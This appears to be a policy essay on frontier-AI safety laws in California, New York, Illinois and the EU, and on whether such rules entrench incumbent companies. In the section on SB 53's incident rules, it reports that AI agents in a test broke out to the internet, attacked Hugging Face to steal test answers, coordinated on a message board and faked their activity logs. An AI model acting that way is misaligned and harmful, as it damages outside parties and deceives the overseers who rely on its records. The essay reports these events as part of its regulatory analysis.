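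Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI provided hundreds of thousands of dollars in support for Wiener's 2026 campaign for Congress. It is reasonable to ask what those employees hoped to gain, but their support doesn't explain why Wiener wrote SB 53. He had introduced a stricter bill in early 2024, and OpenAI as a company had fought both bills.

### Frameworks and an alleged breach

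SB 53 mostly turned an existing practice into a legal duty. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published a framework for the new law in December 2025. The important change was that a large company could now be fined for failing to follow its own framework.

The first prominent accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised in its framework that any model posing a high cybersecurity risk would have special safeguards against acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, but the Midas Project could not find those safeguards.

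OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that high cybersecurity risk alone did not require the extra safeguards, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. Holding companies to their promises gives them a reason to make fewer promises or to word them vaguely. A careful newcomer with a detailed framework could therefore face more legal risk than an established company with a loose one.

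Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company is complying. ARI points out that the law has no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

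The intrusion that Amodei later cited as a reason to slow down was the first serious test of SB 53's incident rule. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw during an internal cybersecurity test in June and July, gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

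The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Did it fit the intrusion? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | Not on the state's reading; the definition involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage |
| A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No; control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
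| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The last kind excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion probably did not apply. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer. But the agents' conduct also had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the state could reasonably have decided that it did not. Snow gave his answer before the investigators published their findings.

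The public therefore learned about the intrusion because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI let the investigators examine only an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, but he had an interest in saying so, and nobody can know how officials would have applied a law that never took effect.

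Laws other than SB 53 have proved more useful to California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). California had laws against deception and public nuisance long before SB 53, and they apply to companies of every size.

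Attorneys general elsewhere have taken a similar approach. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which several of them say OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. If general laws can cover this kind of conduct, AI-specific laws may matter less to safety than either side assumed in 2024. But these cases began after the harm was public, whereas SB 53 is meant to inform the government earlier.

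### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

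OpenAI's request for more regulation from California fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything in SB 53 itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed "meaningful compute". Once OpenAI had paid for these safeguards, a law requiring them of everyone else would cost it little. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI controls, said that large firms could absorb such costs but their competitors might not be able to. Kimura may know the costs well, but his company would also gain customers from such a law.

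Safety was an equally good reason for the request. OpenAI's own agents had just broken into another company, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. The details of an amendment would show which reason mattered more. If the monitoring rule applied only to companies above the revenue line, it would mainly bind OpenAI's largest competitors, which could afford it. Applying it to every frontier developer would be much harder on new labs, because monitoring uses computing power they need for training.

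### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed more after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it than SB 53 did before Newsom signed it. Hochul approved the original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the replacement on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley, the replacement dropped the original's requirement for yearly audits and its ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The lower fines address Jack Clark's objection about smaller companies, but they also help the largest ones.

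The amendments also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. The original version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version instead uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. A new lab with $2 billion from investors and almost no customers could easily have crossed the old spending threshold, but it will stay below the revenue threshold until it has a substantial business. The change therefore favours newcomers, and it also exempts some companies that may be building very capable models.

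Illinois went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Dougherty (2026), and it is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds but differ in several other ways, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Cooley show:

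| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
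| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without registering. This resembles a licence, but the company only has to identify itself and its owners and pay its share of the regulator's costs, and officials do not judge whether the model is safe. Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that the penalty for failing to register or pay is $1,000 a day plus any money owed. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so the requirements could become heavier without another vote in the legislature.

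The fees could favour either large or small companies, depending on how the states divide them, so a company seeking an advantage over its rivals would care about the division. Suppose a regulator costs $10 million a year and covers two companies, one with $65 billion in revenue and one with $600 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $5 million, which is 0.8 percent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.008 percent of the larger one's. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the smaller company pays about $91,000.

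The Illinois audits are the most likely source of a real burden. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects these conditions to limit the supply of auditors considerably at first. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after the rule takes effect will have 90 days before its audit duty begins. It may then have to compete for a scarce auditor with Google and OpenAI, which will have had much longer to find one. Latham, which sells compliance advice and so has little reason to understate the burden, expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need "only modest adjustments" apart from the audits.

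MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that by the time the Illinois legislature passed its bill, OpenAI had endorsed the three states' shared approach, calling it "reverse federalism". This was a considerable change from 2025, when the company complained about inconsistent state rules. A company that expects regulation anyway may sincerely prefer three similar laws to fifty different ones, and so would its smaller competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on safety frameworks.

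The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes too quickly for detailed technical rules. This support is hard to reconcile with the idea that only incumbents and people frightened of AI could favour the laws, though it does not show that the laws are cheap.

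### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to much smaller developers. Since August 2, 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to document how it works, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

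The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group, though a company can contest that and the Commission can add smaller models. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue threshold. At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay before it had any customers. The charge that the rules help incumbents in practice is therefore stronger against the European rules than against SB 53. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) argues that the three American laws together bring the United States closer to the European approach.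 The American laws do impose similar duties, but they spare small companies to a much greater extent.

The EU AI Act does more for open models than the American laws do. If a company publishes a model's weights and other technical information under a free licence, it does not have to give documentation to regulators or to businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The most capable open models are therefore not exempt, although they compete most directly with closed models.

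In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French start-up Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta was far larger than Mistral, so company size does not explain who signed. But Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the act's main duties, so its signature doesn't mean it found the rules easy to bear.

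Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them and impose fines. Developers of models that were already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. For companies with less than €500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million. A company with €10 million in revenue could therefore in theory be fined more than its yearly sales, but this is unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

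An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed a different part of the act, the duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. According to The National Law Review, those duties will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. Many companies that build or use such systems are much smaller than those that train general-purpose models, so the delay probably helps small firms more than OpenAI or Google.

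In 2024 Meta also withheld its new image-processing Llama models from Europe, saying that regulation there was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2 then denied EU-based companies the right to use those models. That hurt European start-ups that wanted a free alternative to closed models. But the dispute was mainly about data protection law, and it began a year before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, so it is weak evidence about those duties.

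### Early evidence on competition

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, which is too short to show whether it discouraged anyone from starting a company. It also covers very few firms. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10²⁶ operations. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) still said that only a few companies and models might meet the thresholds. Too few companies fall on either side of the revenue threshold to compare the two groups.

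Comparing states would not help much either. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, and a company that sells online is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country. If SB 53 changes how companies develop their models, it will also affect customers in Texas.

Some of the critics' predictions already look doubtful. The R Street Institute warned in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that the transparency reports could expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance burdens. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the omission. The burden may be heavy for large developers, but start-ups below the computing threshold don't have to write reports. David Sacks's claim that state regulation was damaging start-ups is therefore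 hard to sustain for SB 53, though it may hold for other state laws. The Reason Foundation, also usually wary of regulation, argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the law leaves room for experiment because it requires disclosure instead of approval.

Open-weight models have not disappeared. Moonshot released Kimi K3 more than six months after SB 53 took effect. This counts against the broadest fears from 2023, that regulation would destroy open-source AI. It is weaker evidence on the narrower worry about liability for modified copies, since SB 53 creates no such liability.

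Kimi K3 is weak evidence for OpenAI's warning that state laws would help Chinese companies. SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit, though California would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing. But writing a safety framework takes a tiny share of a large lab's resources, and Moonshot's progress has much likelier causes than state laws, possibly including the copying that Anthropic alleged.

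Most of the evidence for the claim that these laws help incumbents in practice concerns rules that have only just taken effect or have yet to start. A medium-sized company will become subject to the Illinois audit requirement soon after it crosses the revenue threshold, and the EU's threshold can cover a start-up with no revenue. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the most consequential decisions the state has left. Since working on the study, one of its thirteen authors has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, while Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, has joined OpenAI. Companies and regulators are hiring from the same small group of people who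 understand these laws well enough to implement them.

SB 53's effect on AI safety is just as uncertain. California's first official summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, and it will leave out incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion unless companies report them voluntarily or the state changes its reading of the law. From 2028, the Illinois audits should provide better evidence about compliance costs, because companies will have to pay outside firms for them.

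## How far the earlier cases apply to frontier AI

Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, anyone who wants to predict how AI safety laws will affect competition has to argue from other industries, and the choice of industry largely decides the answer. The best evidence that a safety rule favoured incumbents is the damage to small companies' research after the 1962 drug law. But drug makers and reactor builders need permission in advance, while the first American frontier AI laws mainly require disclosure. Each of the older rules has a closer match among the AI laws and proposals:

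| Earlier rule | What it required | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Food law, 1906 | Truthful labels | SB 53's published plans and ban on false statements |
| Meat inspection, 1906 | Inspectors in the plant | Illinois's audits; Amodei's embedded evaluators |
| Drug review and reactor licensing | Permission in advance | The federal licence Altman proposed in 2023 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production cuts by every maker | Limits on capability or speed of progress |
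| Tobacco law, 2009 | Permission for new products but not old ones | A licence that exempted models already on sale |

SB 53 most resembles the 1906 food law, which let anyone sell without permission and put few restrictions on entry. The Illinois audits could cause more trouble, because a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor would be breaking the law through no fault of its own. Small meat packers faced a similar problem when they could not get an inspector and had to stop selling across state lines.

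### The case for approving models in advance

The main argument for drug-style approval is that it can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, recall the thalidomide disaster and cite a 2024 report in which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls on governments to apply lessons from the FDA to AI. Frances Kelsey of the FDA could keep thalidomide off the American market because its maker needed the agency's clearance. She could not have blocked the drug if the law had only required the company to publish a safety plan. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw downloaded weights the way a drug company can withdraw a pill.

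Requiring approval before sale might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test. An AI law modelled on reactor licensing would require permission to train as well as to release, so a newcomer would have to wait for two approvals.

David Sacks's objection to "a DMV for AI" is based on waiting in a queue. Kahn also quotes his broader complaint that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize". A queue can favour incumbents even if everyone waits equally long. Suppose approval takes ten months, the FDA's usual target, and a start-up spends $20 million a month on staff and computing. The start-up needs $200 million to survive until its first sale, while an established lab can cover its costs with revenue from the models it already sells. After the Hugging Face attack,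 OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, which would have been much harder for a company without other products.

In his reply, Kahn also repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that OpenAI and Anthropic face fewer rules than a San Francisco sandwich shop does, though he noted that California's new law had made this less true. He argued that regulation is not the main reason a few companies dominate the car industry, and that the United States won the Cold War with strict controls on nuclear material. He fairly answers the claim that safety rules destroy competition, but he says little about queues. A restaurant inspector knows what a clean kitchen looks like, but an agency judging a new AI model would be more like the NRC judging an unfamiliar reactor, where the applicant has to help work out what the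 test should be.

Kahn answered Sacks's warning about China by saying that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public. The assessment deals largely with political content, but it is closer to prior approval than anything in the American frontier laws, and Chinese labs have kept releasing models under it.

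Governments can shorten approval queues, as Congress did with the FDA's deadlines and fees. Company influence is harder to fix, because an approval agency makes many separate decisions that companies can try to sway. Ball points out that regulated firms often shape rules subtly, without corruption. A disclosure law gives them fewer chances to do so, because officials mostly receive documents and do not decide who may sell.

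### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides better measurements of compliance costs in software than any of the older cases. From May 25, 2018, it required companies to limit the personal data they handled, keep it secure, and let people see or erase it. It covered lone app developers as well as Google, with a maximum fine of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

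Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, the number of links between sites and suppliers had fallen by 15 percent. Three-quarters of that drop came within two days of the law taking effect, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

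The websites mostly dropped small suppliers. The authors measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

*HHI* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is a supplier's share in percent. Ten equal suppliers would give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly would give 10,000. The index for all suppliers rose from about 146 to 171, or 17 percent. Without Google and Facebook it would have fallen by 6 percent. Both companies lost customers, and the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78 to 72 percent, but their competitors lost a larger proportion of their customers. A rule can therefore take customers from the largest companies and still increase their market share, which people on both sides of the argument about AI tend to overlook.

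Concentration rose by similar amounts at websites with and without consent software. Economists had expected consent forms to cause the increase, because users might agree more readily to share data with a company they recognised. Instead, websites were choosing to keep the big suppliers, perhaps because those suppliers offered a better product or seemed legally safer.

The effect on the whole market did not last. By the end of 2018, sites were using as many suppliers as before, and the concentration index was only 0.6 percent above its starting point. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. These later figures are less reliable because websites had been adding suppliers for years and the study had no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the market may have recovered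 because websites stopped worrying about the law rather than because small suppliers learned to comply.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report a much larger and longer-lasting effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and conclude that GDPR drove out more than a third of the available apps and reduced the number of new apps entering the store by 47.2 percent.

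The loss of new apps that were never released mattered more than the withdrawal of existing ones. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and will withdraw it only if that is too little to justify the cost of compliance, so most withdrawn apps had few users. The developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. In the model, this guess is *r* = *ρ* + *ε*, where *ρ* is what the app will really earn and *ε* is the error. Before the law, the developer goes ahead if *r* is greater than the development cost *C*₀. The law raises that cost to *C*₁ and lowers expected revenue by Δ, so the developer then goes ahead only if *r* − Δ is greater than *C*₁.

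According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. This is close to what would happen if developers could not predict success at all, since successful apps would then become rarer at the same rate as unsuccessful ones. If developers could predict success perfectly, the law would eliminate only apps that hardly anyone wanted. The full study estimates that consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

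These results depend heavily on comparing the years before and after the law, because it applied to any developer with European users, wherever the developer was based, and so left few unaffected apps to compare. The number of new apps had already begun to fall before May 2018, which the paper attributes to developers preparing for the law. New apps fell similarly in Apple's store, so a policy change at Google alone probably did not cause the decline.

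In the same paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers confirm that the law discouraged some developers, but suggest a smaller effect than the loss of a third of all apps. The survey could reach only developers who were still in business, which may explain part of the difference. I am more confident that the law reduced the number of apps than I am about the size of the reduction.

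### Toy testing and the relief for small makers

The American toy-safety law of 2008, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, imposed a fixed cost on each product. In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, had recalled millions of toys, many because Chinese contractors had used lead paint. Congress responded with the law, which tightened limits on lead and required outside laboratories to test children's products.

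Suppose the tests for one design cost $600. A carpenter who sells 50 copies of a wooden train pays $12 per toy, while a company that sells 300,000 copies of a plastic one pays a fifth of a cent. The carpenter pays again for every new design, so the rule is hardest on makers of many different toys in small numbers. Small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to ask for relief. Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped supplying American shops at the end of 2008 and blamed the testing rules.

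Mattel, whose recalls had helped to bring about the law, found the rules easier to meet. The law let a company use its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that managers could not influence the results, and in 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's. Mattel could therefore do its own testing, which a carpenter could not. The clause was reasonable on safety grounds, since a company laboratory may well test more often than an outside one, but it helped Mattel much more than its small competitors.

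In August 2011 Congress exempted companies with annual revenue of $1 million or less from some of the outside testing for products they made in quantities of no more than 7,500 a year. Their toys still had to meet the same safety limits, and outside laboratories still had to check for the most serious dangers, including lead paint. Most of the evidence on how many small makers closed before then comes from the makers themselves. The regulator had also postponed much of the testing requirement, so small makers never faced some of the costs they had feared.

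The toy law supports writing a size threshold into a rule from the start, as California did in SB 53, because relief after three years doesn't help a company that has already left the market. It also shows that an exemption can spare small firms the cost of proving their products are safe without letting them sell dangerous ones. Illinois requires auditors with no financial interest in the developer, which prevents a company from testing its own products, as Mattel did.

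The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A similar size threshold would have protected most of the app developers and toy makers in these cases. It would not necessarily have protected the small website suppliers, because their customers dropped them. A hospital or bank might similarly require an AI supplier to publish a safety framework even if the law exempts that supplier.

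Under the privacy law, websites with a few European visitors cut more suppliers than websites with many. Johnson and his co-authors suspect this was because a site with little European business still risked a fine based on its worldwide revenue. The EU's AI Act calculates its largest fines in a similar way, so a foreign AI company with few European customers may have the most reason to stay out of Europe.

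### Research on which way AI companies push

The privacy and toy laws show what a rule can do to small firms, but they do not show what AI companies are asking for. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared weak rules or none. The possibility that companies would use regulation to limit competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those three experts doubted it. One said that AI companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully, and the other said that regulatory barriers did not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

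Anthropic's revenue has since made the first of those reasons out of date. Some interviewees also described how companies could benefit from stricter rules. A former congressional staffer said that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to meet the same standard. The head of a think tank thought that more self-interested companies could co-opt the positions of those that genuinely supported regulation. This is a version of the alliance charge in which the Baptist is a company.

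Interviews can show what informed people worry about and how they think influence works, but not how often it succeeds, and a sample of 17 is too small to treat the proportions as precise. The researchers chose people partly through their own contacts and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. That avoided the most obvious source of bias but excluded the people who knew what the companies wanted. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The interviewees also gave 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on what public interest a captured policy had betrayed.

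Birhane and her co-authors listed 27 ways in which companies or governments might bring about capture, from lobbying to bribery, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification for them was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the articles.

The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers had shared 25 in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum's articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Two people labeled each article, and before discussion their labels matched completely for 21 articles and not at all for 35. They then settled their differences, but the low initial agreement suggests that other readers would have produced a different count.

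The list also includes things that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture on their own, such as breaking copyright law or exaggerating what a product can do. It has no category for a company that seeks stricter rules to burden its rivals, although setting industry standards comes close. The count therefore can't show that weakening capture is more common than capture of that kind. Birhane and her co-authors say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for.

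Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that safety is an area of AI policy with enormous potential for capture, and that powerful organisations could use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson cites three of his reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These reasons show that capture would be easy, which is good cause to be careful, but they don't show that it has happened. A company that knows more than its regulator can either exaggerate a danger to get a rule that suits it or hide a danger to avoid a rule altogether.

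Drafts of bills are better evidence than any of these studies because they show what changed. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all became weaker before reaching their final text. That fits what most of Wei's interviewees feared, but it does not prove that industry caused every change, since bills often lose provisions as legislators look for votes. Comparing drafts also misses influence on the first draft, where a company could most easily get its own practices written into the law.

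### Differences between AI and the older industries

The cost of training already keeps most companies out of frontier AI. At the prices used earlier, one training run at SB 53's threshold costs about $139 million, so a compliance bill of $2 million would add about 1.4 percent, whereas a toy maker's testing bill could exceed its profit on the toy. This weakens the effect charge, because a disclosure rule can hardly exclude companies that already can't afford the chips. It also gives incumbents less reason to seek such a rule. But with so few competitors, losing one would matter more than losing one of a million apps, and a handful of companies can coordinate more easily than a crowded industry. Amodei points out that open models only partly solve the problem, since people need computing power to run them too.

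Foreign and open-weight competitors also weaken the claim that safety rules help incumbents in practice, at least for laws that only require disclosure. A rule cannot raise the costs of a company beyond its reach, and Altria found that illegal vapes took customers that an approval system might have sent to it. Chinese labs can publish models that Americans download without either side dealing with an American regulator. But the same competition gives American labs a reason to ask for stronger rules, such as a ban on hosting foreign models or a licence requirement for anyone who does. A government could enforce such rules against American cloud companies and their business customers, but not against someone with a copy at home. These rules would help incumbents much more than SB 53 does.

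Computing thresholds for AI go out of date unusually fast. The toy law's limits of $1 million and 7,500 units still describe a small business years later. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would fall from about $14 million to $3.5 million in four years. The rule would then cover much smaller companies without being amended, which strengthens the effect charge. A revenue threshold avoids this problem. Better training methods could have the opposite effect, by producing dangerous models with too little computing for the rule to cover them. Wei's interviewees described industry attempts to raise the EU's computing threshold so that it would cover fewer models.

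AI developers are also among the main sources of warnings about their own products. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their products were dangerous, and DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory rubbish. When a company issues the warning itself, the funding and alliance charges become more plausible, because the company has a commercial interest and a large influence on what the public fears. But such warnings can also cost it money. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI and was making business harder for AI companies. Amodei blamed the public's hostility on a crisis of trust. Baker's complaint is in some tension with Sacks's theory that fear is Anthropic's commercial strategy, though they could both be right if the warnings hurt the whole industry and mainly Anthropic benefited. Warnings are better evidence of danger when they come from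 people with no stake in a developer, as with the ozone theory, which two academic chemists published.

Regulators who depend on the industry's expertise are vulnerable to capture of either kind. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influenced policy by controlling what information officials received. A developer can use that control to persuade officials that a risk is small, or that its own safety methods are the only acceptable ones. The danger is greater when officials must approve a model than when a developer must publish a plan, because officials have to understand a model to approve it, whereas outsiders can criticise a published plan. The NRC's long experience with water-cooled reactors gave existing designs an advantage without anyone planning it, and an AI agency staffed by people from two or three labs could come to favour those labs' methods in the same way.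 Wei and his co-authors recommend building technical expertise inside government and funding outside research with non-industry money. Both would also make it easier to tell whether a company's warning was true.
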